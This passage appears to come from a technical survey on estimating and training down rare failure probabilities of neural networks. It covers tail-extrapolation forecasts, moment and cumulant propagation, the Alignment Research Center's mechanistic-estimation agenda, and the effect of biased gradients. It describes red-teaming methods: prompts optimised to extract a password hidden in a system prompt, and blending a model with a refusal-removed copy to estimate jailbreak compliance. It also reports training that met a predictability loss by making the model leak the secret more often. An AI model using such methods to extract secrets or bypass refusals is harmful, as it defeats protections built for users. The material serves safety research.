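L = Σⱼ wⱼ × (Q̂ⱼ − Yⱼ)²

The sum covers only the ranks where the line extrapolates beyond the fit set. The weights wⱼ make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. Both Q̂ⱼ and Yⱼ depend on the model, and the gradient flows through both.

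Schwarzer and Niekum also work out where forecast errors come from. With only ten points, the line overpredicts on average even when the tail is exactly exponential. If the deployment set is 100 times larger than the fit set, the forecast of its worst score is too high by about 1.5 times the distance over which the tail falls by a factor of e. Tails that fall faster than an exponential add to the overprediction. The dangerous error comes from a rare type of input that appears in deployment but not in the fit set, because the forecast is then too low. If a fraction ε of inputs are of this type, the probability of such a mismatch is about

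exp(−Mε) × (1 − exp(−Nε))

Minimising L without restriction often made models predictable by making many of their risk scores worse. Because the line tends to overpredict, raising the actual scores to meet the forecast reduces the error. In one illustrative run, the model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the line forecast a 35% chance that the worst prompt would extract the password, and the true figure was 93%. After training, both were about 98%. Schwarzer and Niekum note that, in the extreme, a model that leaks the password to almost everyone has a very predictable tail.

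Their remedy is a mask that keeps an input's gradient contribution only if following it would lower that input's risk score. Among deployment inputs, the mask keeps those that the line underpredicts. For fit inputs, they compute the derivative of L with respect to each of the ten scores and keep the inputs whose derivative is positive. The mask doesn't change the value of the loss, but the resulting update is no longer the loss's gradient.

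They also redraw the split between fit and deployment sets at every step. With a fixed split, the optimiser raised the scores of the particular fit inputs without changing those of the deployment inputs, so the forecasts looked accurate in training but were far off on new data.

### The password and gridworld experiments

The password experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Its system prompt contained a one-token password and an instruction never to reveal it. The risk score was −log(−log p), where p is the probability that the next token is the password. Each password had 1,864 moderately difficult prompts and six much stronger ones, which the researchers had optimised to extract the password. The fit set had only 44 prompts, so it usually contained none of the strong ones. The deployment set had 891. The researchers trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others,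 with ten random seeds. A penalty kept the model's next-token predictions close to those of the original model.

The main comparison was with a model trained directly to lower the probability of revealing the password, using the same prompts and penalty. Both methods reduced the probability for the worst test prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude, from roughly 0.07. The other results favoured the forecast loss:

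- The squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt fell about 60-fold, or 75-fold after a simple correction to the forecasts. Direct training improved it less than 20-fold, with or without the correction.
- On ordinary chat prompts, the model's predictions changed over 100 times less than with direct training.

In a smaller test on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with three seeds, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of only 1.4. The larger model's forecasts were better to begin with, so they had less room to improve. This test did not include a comparison with direct training.

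The second experiment trained a policy to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had traps in three quarters of the cells. The risk score was the policy's expected regret, meaning how far its expected reward fell short of the best possible. The researchers could compute this score exactly. With 96 layouts in the fit set and 1,920 in the deployment set, the formula above gives an 82% chance that the dense trap layouts appear only in deployment. The table shows improvements over the original policy, averaged over 30 seeds.

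| | Forecast loss | Direct training on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.27 times higher | 1.18 times higher |
| Worst-case regret | 3.5 times lower | 2.6 times lower |
| Squared forecast error | 14 times lower | 15 times lower |
| Squared forecast error after correction | 52 times lower | 26 times lower |

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the fall in worst-case regret to the mask. The mask stops the optimiser from raising any risk scores, so the main way to fix a forecast that is too low is to make the hard layout less risky.

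These experiments show that gradients through a fitted tail can train a network, but they give little evidence about reducing failures too rare to sample. The training pools contained the strong prompts and the trap layouts, about three per deployment set on average, so the model learned from failures the researchers already had. In the password game, direct training reduced the worst case just as much. Schwarzer and Niekum also constructed the rare inputs themselves and left naturally occurring failures for later work. They examined several scores on a million real chat conversations and found that the shape of the tail varied widely between scores, so a single type of curve is unlikely to fit them all.

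### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A fit can also use a series of models instead of a set of inputs. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with a harmful request by mixing the model with a version that has lost its tendency to refuse. At each token, they blend the two models' logits, with weight α on the original model and 1 − α on the unsafe one. They find that the logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly linear in α when the rate is below 50%.

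The procedure has two stages:

1. Starting at α = 0.95, lower α in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each setting, until at least half of the responses comply.
2. Move back towards α = 1, drawing up to 100 responses at each setting, until none comply. Fit a line to the logarithms of the nonzero rates and extend it to α = 1.

They tested this on harmful requests from a standard set of 200, using those that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to identify which of them the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. It matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses and did better than importance sampling. The score depends only on how the method ranks the requests. Estimates that were all ten times too high would have scored equally well, so the result doesn't establish how accurate the probabilities are.

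The method fits a line to counts of compliant responses, so it doesn't yield a gradient as it stands. Pernice and Aranguri don't discuss training, but a trainer could construct a gradient. The blended models sample their outputs, so the gradient of each log rate is the average score function among the compliant responses at that setting. The extrapolated value is a weighted sum of the log rates, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients.

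If the line is fitted to five evenly spaced settings from α = 0.5 to α = 0.7, the weights are −1.4, −0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. Descent would therefore reduce compliance at the three safer settings but increase it at the other two, because making the line steeper also lowers its value at α = 1. The extrapolated log rate is also noisier than the five it is based on, with 6.6 times the variance of each if they are independent and equally noisy. A trainer could drop the negative terms, as Schwarzer and Niekum's mask does, but would still need to check the original model's compliance rate by another method.

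## Propagating activation distributions through the network

A normal fit to the margins needs only their mean and standard deviation, which moment propagation computes from the network's weights. It starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates the mean and covariance of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. Because it draws no samples, its estimate of P has no sampling noise, and automatic differentiation can compute the gradient directly. Its errors come from treating each layer's activations as normally distributed, and they can be very large in the tail.

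### The algorithm

Suppose the inputs are normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the network alternates linear layers with ReLU activations, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each layer takes four steps:

1. Apply the linear part. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector c, the new mean is m = Wμ + c and the new covariance is C = WΣWᵀ. This step is exact for any input distribution.
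2. Treat each result z as normal, with its own mean m and standard deviation s, and compute the mean and second moment of its ReLU from the formulas below. The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean.
3. Compute the covariance between each pair of ReLU outputs i and j. The simplest approximation is Cᵢⱼ × Φ(mᵢ/sᵢ) × Φ(mⱼ/sⱼ), where the last two factors are the probabilities that the units are active.
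4. Use these means and covariances as μ and Σ for the next layer.

The formulas for step 2 are

E[ReLU(z)] = m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

E[ReLU(z)²] = (m² + s²) × Φ(m/s) + m × s × φ(m/s)

The last linear layer gives the mean m and standard deviation s of the failure margin, and the estimate of P is Φ(m/s).

ReLU has a kink at zero, but its average over a normal distribution is a smooth function of the mean m and standard deviation s. The derivative of the first formula is Φ(m/s) with respect to m and φ(m/s) with respect to s. The final formula contains no indicator function, so backpropagation through these steps gives a gradient for every weight, including weights that move the failure boundary.

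### A small network in numbers

For example, a network might have two independent standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂. The model fails when ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) reaches a threshold b. Both hidden units have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5.

With m = 0 and s = 1, the formulas give each ReLU output a mean of 0.399 and a second moment of 0.5, so its variance is 0.341. The covariance between the two outputs is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 under the simple approximation and 0.145 exactly. With the exact covariance, the sum has mean 0.798 and variance 2 × 0.341 + 2 × 0.145 = 0.972, so its standard deviation is 0.986. The estimate of P is then Φ((0.798 − b)/0.986).

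| Threshold b | True P | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.0105 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6.93 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The estimate is 12% too low at the first threshold, 18 times too low at the second and more than 100,000 times too low at the third, where the true P is the same as in the running example. The mean and variance are correct in every row, but the shape of the distribution is wrong. In the tail, both units are active and the output equals z₁ + z₂, which has a standard deviation of 1.73. The zeros that ReLU produces elsewhere reduce the overall standard deviation to 0.986. The log-gradient with respect to b is less inaccurate, and at the third threshold its estimate is −6.5 when the true value is −2.4.

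### What the covariances cost

For a layer of n units, the full covariance matrix has n² entries, and updating it takes a number of operations proportional to n³. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* counts about 7n³ operations per hidden layer, while passing one input through the layer takes about 2n². At a width of 256, propagating the covariance therefore takes as many operations as running about 900 inputs, far fewer than the 3.2 million draws that plain sampling needs in the running example.

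A version that takes less compute keeps only the variances and treats the units as independent. The variance of each linear output is then the sum of the input variances, each multiplied by its squared weight, and the calculation takes about as much compute as running the network on two inputs. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) shows that this method can badly underestimate the variance. The paper's example network copies a standard normal input x into several units and averages the copies, so its output is x. Treating k copies as independent gives the output a variance of 1/k instead of 1. If such a network had four copies and failed when its output exceeded 4, this method would estimate P as Φ(−8), or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the full covariance would give the exact answer, about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

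### From Bayesian networks to exact moments

Much of this method grew out of work on Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random and follow a distribution learned in training. Even a fixed input then produces a random output, and the same formulas describe its mean and covariance. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU output in 1999, but the formula for the covariance between two ReLU outputs came later.

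In 2019, Anqi Wu and colleagues introduced deterministic variational inference (DVI), which approximates this covariance by working outwards from two limiting cases, zero means and very large ones. In 2024, Oren Wright, Yorie Nakahira and José Moura published covariance propagation, which uses a series:

Cov[σ(zᵢ), σ(zⱼ)] = Σₖ aₖ,ᵢ × aₖ,ⱼ × Cᵢⱼᵏ / k!, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Here σ is the activation function and aₖ,ᵢ is the k-th derivative of E[σ(zᵢ)] with respect to mᵢ. For ReLU, the k = 1 term is the simple approximation in step 3. In the small network, one term gives 0.125 and two terms give 0.1449, while the exact value is 0.1453.

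Kuang and Lin replace the series with closed formulas for ReLU, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), step and sine activations. They also cover residual layers, which most large networks use and which add a linear copy of the input to the activations. The layer's covariance then needs an extra term for the covariance between the activations and the linear copy. For ReLU, this term is the covariance before the activation times Φ(m/s). If y = ReLU(x) + x and x is standard normal, the variance of y is 0.341 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.341. Leaving out the covariance between ReLU(x) and x would give 1.341.

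With one hidden layer, their method computes the output's mean and covariance exactly. On deeper random networks with widely spread inputs, its median error was tens to thousands of times smaller than that of common alternatives. On a Bayesian network, it was about ten times more accurate than a leading deterministic method. Their error measure compares the result with a normal distribution that has the true mean and covariance, so it doesn't test whether the method gets the tail right.

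Gradients through propagated moments can train small networks well. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on eight standard regression datasets and ranked eight methods by the probability each gave to held-out data. The table shows some of the average ranks, where lower is better.

| Method | Average rank |
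|---|---|
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 2.63 |
| DVI, variances only | 2.75 |
| DVI, full covariance | 4.13 |
| Covariance propagation | 5.63 |
| Bayes by Backprop, which samples the weights | 6.63 |

All three moment-propagation methods did better than training the same kind of Bayesian network with sampled weights. Keeping the full covariance makes the moments more accurate, but it didn't help DVI in this comparison. Thompson and colleagues also report that the approximation errors build up with depth. After five layers, DVI distorts the output distribution significantly, and it has been competitive only in networks with one or two layers.

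### Accurate in the bulk, wrong in the tail

These rankings depend mostly on ordinary data points, so good results are little evidence of accuracy on rare failures. Thompson and colleagues measured DVI's error directly by applying it to trained networks and comparing its output distribution with a large sample. With 128 units in the Bayesian layer, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, averaged 0.017 and was at most 0.064 for any test input. An absolute error of 0.017 is harmless for an event with probability 0.5 but far too large to be a useful bound for one with probability 10⁻⁶.

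In their example, which predicted the size of French car-insurance claims, DVI's estimate of the chance that a high-risk driver's claim would exceed €80,000 was about 10⁸ times too low. An average over 1,000 sampled networks was just as far off, and sampling needed 10¹¹ draws to agree with their own method. DVI's log-likelihood was 0.069 below that of their method for a typical claim, but 40.7 below per claim on the largest 0.1% of claims.

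Their method computes the characteristic function of a layer's output instead of using the normal approximation. This function is the Fourier transform of the output's density and determines the whole distribution. The method handles only one random layer and assumes that the units are independent. They are independent when each unit has its own random weights, but generally not when the weights are fixed and all the units share a random input, as in this failure problem.

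We can calculate the tail error exactly for a single squared input. Let x be standard normal, and suppose the model fails when x² ≥ 16. The failure probability P is then the probability that x is at least 4 or at most −4, which is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The mean of x² is 1 and its variance is 2, so the threshold is 15/√2 = 10.6 standard deviations above the mean.

| | True value | Normal distribution with the correct mean and variance |
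|---|---|---|
| P | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Derivative of log P with respect to the threshold | −0.53 | −7.6 |

The estimate of P is too small by a factor of more than 10²¹, and the log-gradient is 14 times too large, because the normal tail falls off much faster than the tail of x². At threshold t, the tail of x² falls off roughly as exp(−t/2), and the normal tail as exp(−(t − 1)²/4). Minimizing log P with this gradient would give the failure penalty 14 times its intended weight relative to the task loss, while minimizing P itself would give the penalty practically no weight.

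With several parameters, the gradient's direction can be wrong too. Suppose the margin is ax₁ + d(x₂² − 1)/√2 − 6, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normals and a = d = 1. The two random terms both have mean 0 and variance 1, so a normal approximation gives a and d equal gradients, and a gradient step would change them equally. But most failures come from the squared term, and the exact boundary gradient is more than six times larger for d than for a.

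The approximation can also give a positive probability to failures that cannot happen. In an example from Kuang and Lin, a hidden unit outputs either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next layer tests whether that output exceeds 3, which it never does. But the output has mean 1 and variance 1, so the normal approximation gives a probability of Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. Training on this estimate would change the model to prevent an impossible failure.

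Kuang and Lin prove an error bound for moment matching in deep networks, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate tail probability. If the spread of the inputs shrinks by a factor of λ, the error of moment matching falls as λ⁻⁴, compared with λ⁻² for approximating each layer by a straight line. The theorem requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. It also bounds the error only for functions of the output whose first four derivatives are at most 1 in size, which excludes a failure indicator. An indicator smoothed by a Gaussian with bandwidth 0.1 has a fourth derivative of up to about 5,500, so the bound would have to be multiplied by at least that much. Even then, it would limit only the absolute error, which can be small but still much larger than P.

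### The Alignment Research Center's layer-by-layer models

The Alignment Research Center is interested in this approach mainly because, like tail extrapolation, it doesn't have to find a failing input. The center treats the model and a program that detects catastrophic outputs as one network, which outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. A layer-by-layer activation model consists of a family of distributions for each layer and a rule for choosing the next layer's distribution from the current one. Moment propagation is the case where the family is the normal distributions and the rule minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true result.

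The center illustrates the possible advantage with a detector that flags an action only if it is too large in 20 directions at once. If each condition holds independently for one input in a hundred, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could estimate a probability that small by sampling, but multiplying the 20 separate probabilities gives it.

The same document proposes a form of adversarial training. The adversary picks the mean and covariance of the inputs to maximize the estimated probability of catastrophe, and the trainer then changes the model to lower it. This covers a whole region of inputs at once, including ones nobody has written down.

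The center also describes a richer family of distributions, in which each activation vector is a sum of feature vectors with independent random strengths. It would compute each layer's features from the previous layer's, so features that matter only for rare inputs could in principle be included. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence is an average, so a feature that signals lethal actions might hardly affect it. The center has not settled on a loss that gives such features enough weight.

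The paper describes layer-by-layer models as fundamentally flawed for two reasons. One is that such models lose information about how the network computed each activation. Thomas Read gives the example of a network whose first layer outputs x and h(x), where h is a complicated function that equals 0 or 1 about equally often. The next layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two results agree. They always do, but a model that can't capture how h(x) depends on x treats them as two independent coin flips and estimates the probability of agreement as 0.5. The center suggests modeling all the layers together, so that the estimate can account for the repeated calculation.

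The other problem, which Eric Neyman illustrated, concerns combinations of activations that no input can produce. If the activation model gives them positive probability, and the network contains a check that they never occur, the estimate will wrongly include some chance that the check fails. If the activation model excludes them, it is effectively a distribution over real inputs, so the estimated risk can be nonzero only if that distribution includes an input that fails. Suppose a function has a 50% chance of being zero everywhere and a 50% chance of equalling 1 on exactly one of N inputs, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N), but no distribution over real inputs can reliably provide it. The center therefore suggests tracking summary quantities such as moments, without requiring any actual distribution to have them.

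### Higher cumulants and wide random networks

Cumulant propagation works in this way. Cumulants describe a distribution's shape. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the covariances, and the third-order ones measure skewness. For a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K, so K = 2 is close to the moment propagation described above.

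Linear layers transform cumulants exactly. For activations, the method expands the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which are suited to averages over a normal distribution, and drops the terms that involve cumulants above order K. For a final failure threshold, including the skewness γ of the margin changes the estimate to

P ≈ Φ(−z) + (γ/6) × (z² − 1) × φ(z)

where z is the distance from the mean margin to failure in standard deviations.

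This correction helps when the margin's distribution is already close to normal, but it can't fix an estimate that is far off. In the squared-input example, γ is 2.83 and the corrected estimate is 8 × 10⁻²⁴, which is still about 10¹⁹ times too small. The correction can also produce a negative probability. With z = 3 and γ = −0.5, the formula gives −0.0016, so log P is undefined and can't be differentiated for training.

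Wide networks with random weights are a favourable case. Each unit adds up many weakly related activations, so by the central limit theorem its input is nearly normal, and the higher cumulants shrink as the network gets wider. For a fixed depth, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. The best version of the method provably reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activations and requires ε² to fall at least as fast as 1/n².

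The method needs two refinements for its error to keep falling as the network gets wider. It computes each activation's variance separately instead of using the truncated expansion, and when K is odd, it also tracks one overall total from the next order.

The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 12 hidden layers and widths of up to 256. Each network had its own random weights, and the task was to estimate its average output over standard normal inputs. About 17 billion samples per network supplied the true values. At a width of 256, the best versions compared with plain sampling as follows, for the same number of arithmetic operations:

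| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times lower than sampling |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

The paper conjectures that the error grows with the number of layers L as (L/n)ᴷ, while sampling error doesn't grow with depth. It also counts operations instead of measuring running time. Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, says that the method often does worse than sampling when measured by running time because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

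The rare-event tests replaced the last activation with a threshold that output 1 when a unit exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They used K = 3 on networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers before the threshold, and covered 205 sets of random weights. The method took about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling becomes useless below a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The method's relative error was under 30% for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, and it beat all the alternatives down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

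Fitting a normal distribution to sampled margins, as in Gaussian Logit Difference, did about as well as using a normal distribution with propagated mean and variance, so calculating the moments instead of sampling them helped little by itself. Adding a sampled third cumulant improved the estimate, and calculating that cumulant from the weights improved it further. At the smallest probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero, which has a relative error of 100%. By this measure, an estimate that is a thousand times too low scores only slightly worse than one that is ten times too low, although the difference would matter when training to minimise log P. The test also measured only the probabilities, not their gradients.

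### Mechanistic training

The Alignment Research Center calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network instead of assuming that unseen inputs resemble those already tried. Mechanistic training is gradient descent on such an estimate. The center argues that this method could make a model avoid a dangerous event that never occurred during training, because the estimate could reflect how the event might come about. The method might also reduce the model's ordinary performance somewhat.

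*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tests the procedure on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher had random weights and a width of 16, the student had a width of 8, and both had four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs, A and B:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

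The right-hand side contains only means, variances and a covariance. To compute them, the researchers treated the two networks as a single network that receives two copies of the same input, and propagated the mean and covariance through it with K = 2. They compared this with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on batches of 36 inputs, which takes about as many operations per step. Both methods ran for 256 steps with separately tuned learning rates.

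Mechanistic training worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. The paper suggests two explanations. First, its accuracy guarantees apply only to random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Second, a biased estimate can push the parameters in the same wrong direction at every step, whereas sampling noise tends to average out over many steps.

The paper also credits Kirsten Fischer and colleagues (2022) with training small networks this way on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. They described the input distribution for each class by the mean and covariance of its images, so the method can work with real data when a few moments describe the data well enough. Both this work and the distillation test used an ordinary average loss, so neither shows whether training a network on a propagated estimate of a rare failure probability would make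 it fail less often.

### The debate over trained networks

The strongest results so far are for random weights, and trained weights will probably be harder to handle. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a network with one very wide hidden layer and trains only the weights after it. The center does not expect cumulant propagation to work even in this case. The output weights can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones, so dropping the high orders may discard most of the answer. Training against the estimate could make this worse because it can lower the estimate without preventing failures, as with a normal fit to the margins.

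The center's reply is to give the estimator advice about what training has built into the network. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, that lets a mechanistic estimate match the accuracy of sampling in the same running time. In a stronger version of the conjecture, a second algorithm could build this explanation alongside training, using compute proportional to that of training. The center expects such estimates to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these have more structure to exploit.

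The center has a partial solution for the network with one trained layer. The advice would be the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and the cumulants would follow from an infinite sum over products of those coefficients. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For less extreme widths, the center was still looking for an efficient method when it described this work.

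A more general objection comes from computational complexity. A model might misbehave whenever its input solves a particular logic puzzle, and estimating how often that happens is at least NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work for every puzzle. The Alignment Research Center accepts this and aims only for a reasonable estimate. For example, if the puzzle consists of m random clauses that each rule out one of the eight possible settings of three true-or-false variables, the probability that a random input satisfies all of them is (7/8)ᵐ on average over such puzzles. This estimate is reasonable unless the puzzle was selected for having more solutions. That selection would have happened during training, and the center hopes to learn about it by following the training process.

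Following training may also be necessary because a network's finished weights might hide its structure. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its input–output behaviour. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing the finished weights would not help. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, gives this as a reason to record structure while training creates it.

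The input distribution is also difficult to handle because nobody has a formula for what users will type. The account proposes fitting a distribution to real inputs and analysing the model mechanistically on it. It argues that trusting samples is acceptable for the inputs because training has optimised the model, but not the data, to look good to the developers. The center had spent very little time on this part of the problem.

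David Matolcsi, who took part in the center's research on tail risk, wrote a separate critique of its agenda. According to the same account, the critique predates the conjecture about matching sampling and so leaves out much of what the center now considers central. But for trained networks, the agenda depends on finding structure and turning it into advice, and the account's author admits that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". The author adds that continued failure to solve even simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

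## Running the training and checking its gradients

The right gradient for a model depends mainly on whether its outputs are random, whether any search can find its failures, and whether the trainer knows the input density.

| Situation | Gradient | Main bias | Main source of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random output; a proposal can produce failures | Score function with importance weights | Failure modes the proposal misses | Uneven weights, many parameters |
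| Random output; samplers reach failures only in stages | Score function averaged over Markov chains | Failure modes the chains have not reached | Correlated samples |
| Deterministic output; known input density; boundary easy to locate | Boundary gradient | Pieces of boundary the search misses | Search directions that miss or graze the boundary |
| Deterministic output; failures findable; boundary hard to locate | Smoothed indicator | Near misses that count as failures | Few draws near the boundary |
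| No findable failures; sampled inputs only | Fitted tail | Wrong tail shape | Random variation in the observed margins |
| No findable failures; known input mean and covariance | Moment propagation | Normal approximation | None |

Computing importance weights on inputs requires the input density. A trainer who has only logged user prompts must first fit a density to them, and the gradient is then that of the failure probability under the fitted distribution. This problem does not arise for weights on random outputs, because the model computes their probabilities.

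### How gradient bias reaches the finished model

Suppose the task in the running example favours a threshold of 2, with a task loss of ½(b − 2)². Adding a penalty of 0.5 log P gives the objective

½(b − 2)² + 0.5 log P(b)

Gradient descent stops where the slopes of the two terms cancel. The table compares the exact gradient with Gaussian-smoothed ones, which are biased because they count near misses.

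| Bandwidth τ | Final b | True P at that b | Relative to the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 4.22 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 3.99 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.54 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 16 |

With τ = 0.5, the smoothed log-gradient is 19% too small, yet the trained model fails 16 times as often. The objective is fairly flat around its minimum, so a small error in the gradient moves the stopping point a long way, and P changes exponentially with b. Near the optimum, a 1% error in the size of the penalty's gradient changes the final P by about 19%.

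The training curve would not reveal that the run had stopped too early. At b = 3.54 the true objective is only 0.12 above its minimum, and the smoothed probability, 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, looks like a cautious measurement because it overestimates P.

A smaller step size reduces the effect of noise but not the 0.68 shift caused by smoothing. If each gradient carried independent noise with standard deviation 1, b would wander around its stopping point by about 0.1 with a step size of 0.01, and by about 0.03 with a step size of 0.001.

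Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the squared bias is at most m times the squared gradient plus a constant ζ², with m below 1. Let γ be the step size, σ² the variance of the noise, and C the largest curvature of the loss. They also assume that the squared gradient is at least 2a times the excess loss, which is the loss minus its minimum. For noise of constant size and a small enough step, the expected excess loss after T steps is then at most

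(1 − γa(1 − m))ᵀ × initial excess + (ζ² + γCσ²) / (2a(1 − m))

The first term vanishes as training continues. The noise term shrinks with the step size, but the ζ² term does not, so it leaves an error floor. In the worked example, the curvature lies between 0.5 and 1, so a = 0.5 and C = 1. The bias never exceeds 0.36 as b goes from 2 to 3.54. With m = 0 and no noise, the bound on the excess loss is 0.13, and the actual excess is 0.12.

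Ajalloeian and Stich checked the error floor on a ten-dimensional least-squares problem by adding a constant of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient. Adding 0.001 changed the final error only when the gradients had no noise, while adding 0.1 determined the final error with or without noise. Noise can therefore mask a bias until the trainer reduces the step size.

They also give an example in which bias prevents convergence altogether. For x above 1, the loss is |x|, which has a slope of 1, but the gradient estimate is always 2 too low. Descent therefore uses a slope of −1 and increases x forever. Failure penalties carry a similar risk when training can keep lowering the estimate of P without changing P itself, as it can with some fitted tails.

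### Which biases are harmless

Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026), in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization*, distinguish absolute errors, which limit the accuracy an optimiser can guarantee, from errors that shrink with the gradient, which usually do little harm. They also describe a benign bias, where the average estimate is a positive constant times the true gradient. The average estimate still points in the right direction, so the bias only affects the speed of descent.

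Bias in the gradient of log P can do more harm when log P is a penalty added to a task loss. If log P were the whole objective, a gradient 19% too small would only slow training. With a task loss, the same error changes the balance between the two terms. The penalty's gradient stays large at the optimum, where it cancels the task's gradient, so a fixed percentage error in it leaves the total gradient wrong even there. In the worked example, smoothing with τ = 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the penalty weight from 0.5 to 0.41.

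A trainer can correct such an error by adjusting the weight. With τ = 0.5, a weight of 0.62 brings b back to 4.22. But finding that weight requires a separate, accurate estimate of P, and the correction fails when the bias changes the gradient's direction, for instance by giving a rare failure mode too much influence compared with a common one.

Some biases shrink with more computation. The self-normalised log-gradient has a ratio bias of 0.14% with 100 shared draws, which would change the final P by less than 3%. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (2018) derives convergence rates for estimates like this, which approach the true gradient as the sample grows, and finds them similar to those for unbiased gradients. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) treats the bias as a design parameter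 that the user can drive to zero by collecting more data or narrowing the smoothing. In the worked example, only the last bandwidth matters. A run that starts with τ = 0.5 and finishes with τ = 0.1 ends at 4.18 if it runs long enough at 0.1.

Batch size matters more for bias than for noise. Berahas and colleagues show that when gradients are unbiased, their bound on the total number of samples doesn't depend on batch size until the batches are very large. Small batches need smaller steps and more of them, but each step uses fewer samples. With a self-normalised estimate, small batches also increase the bias, and smaller steps don't remove it.

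### Stale proposals and uneven weights

A proposal that suits the model at the start of training can become unsuitable as the failures move. In the running example, suppose the proposal stays at N(4, 1) while training raises b:

| Threshold b | Draws that fail | Squared relative error of P, old proposal | With the proposal moved to N(b, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 16% | 11 | 5.7 |
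| 6 | 2.3% | 69 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 0.13% | 1,040 | 8.1 |

At b = 5, a batch of 1,000 draws still contains about 160 failures, enough to refit the proposal's mean. At b = 7 it contains about one, so the trainer would have to work through easier thresholds again, which takes much more computation than refitting early.

With more inputs, an old proposal can give poor estimates even when many of its draws still fail. Suppose the failure region starts as x₁ ≥ 4, and training turns it by 30 degrees towards x₂ without changing its distance from the mean. About 30% of draws from the old proposal still fail, but most of these lie to one side of the most probable failures, and the few that land near them carry nearly all the weight. The squared relative error rises from 4.5 to about 370. Someone who monitors only the share of failing draws would miss this.

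If one draw carries most of the weight in a batch, the self-normalised gradient estimate is close to that draw's score, and the update mostly reduces the probability of that one output. Capping the weights makes the steps less erratic but introduces a bias that remains as long as the cap is in place. Using a better proposal, or mixing the current one with a broader one, addresses the cause of the uneven weights.

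### Failure modes the proposal never visits

Suppose a model has two failure modes with a probability of 10⁻⁵ each, and the proposal produces only one of them. The first estimate of P is 10⁻⁵, which looks close enough to the true value of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Training then suppresses the mode that the proposal produces, so the estimate falls towards zero while the true P stays at about 10⁻⁵.

The log objective makes this worse. Once the visible mode's probability falls to 10⁻⁸, it accounts for only 0.1% of the true P and would contribute almost nothing to the exact gradient of log P. But the estimated gradient gives it full weight, so training keeps sacrificing task performance to shrink a mode that hardly affects the true P.

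Schwarzer and Niekum point out that building a proposal that covers every kind of failure usually requires the information the sampling is meant to provide. They cite studies that found harmful prompts cluster into several failure modes, so a search that has found one mode may easily have missed others. They also note that importance sampling has to produce many failures during testing, which may be unacceptable when each failure does real damage.

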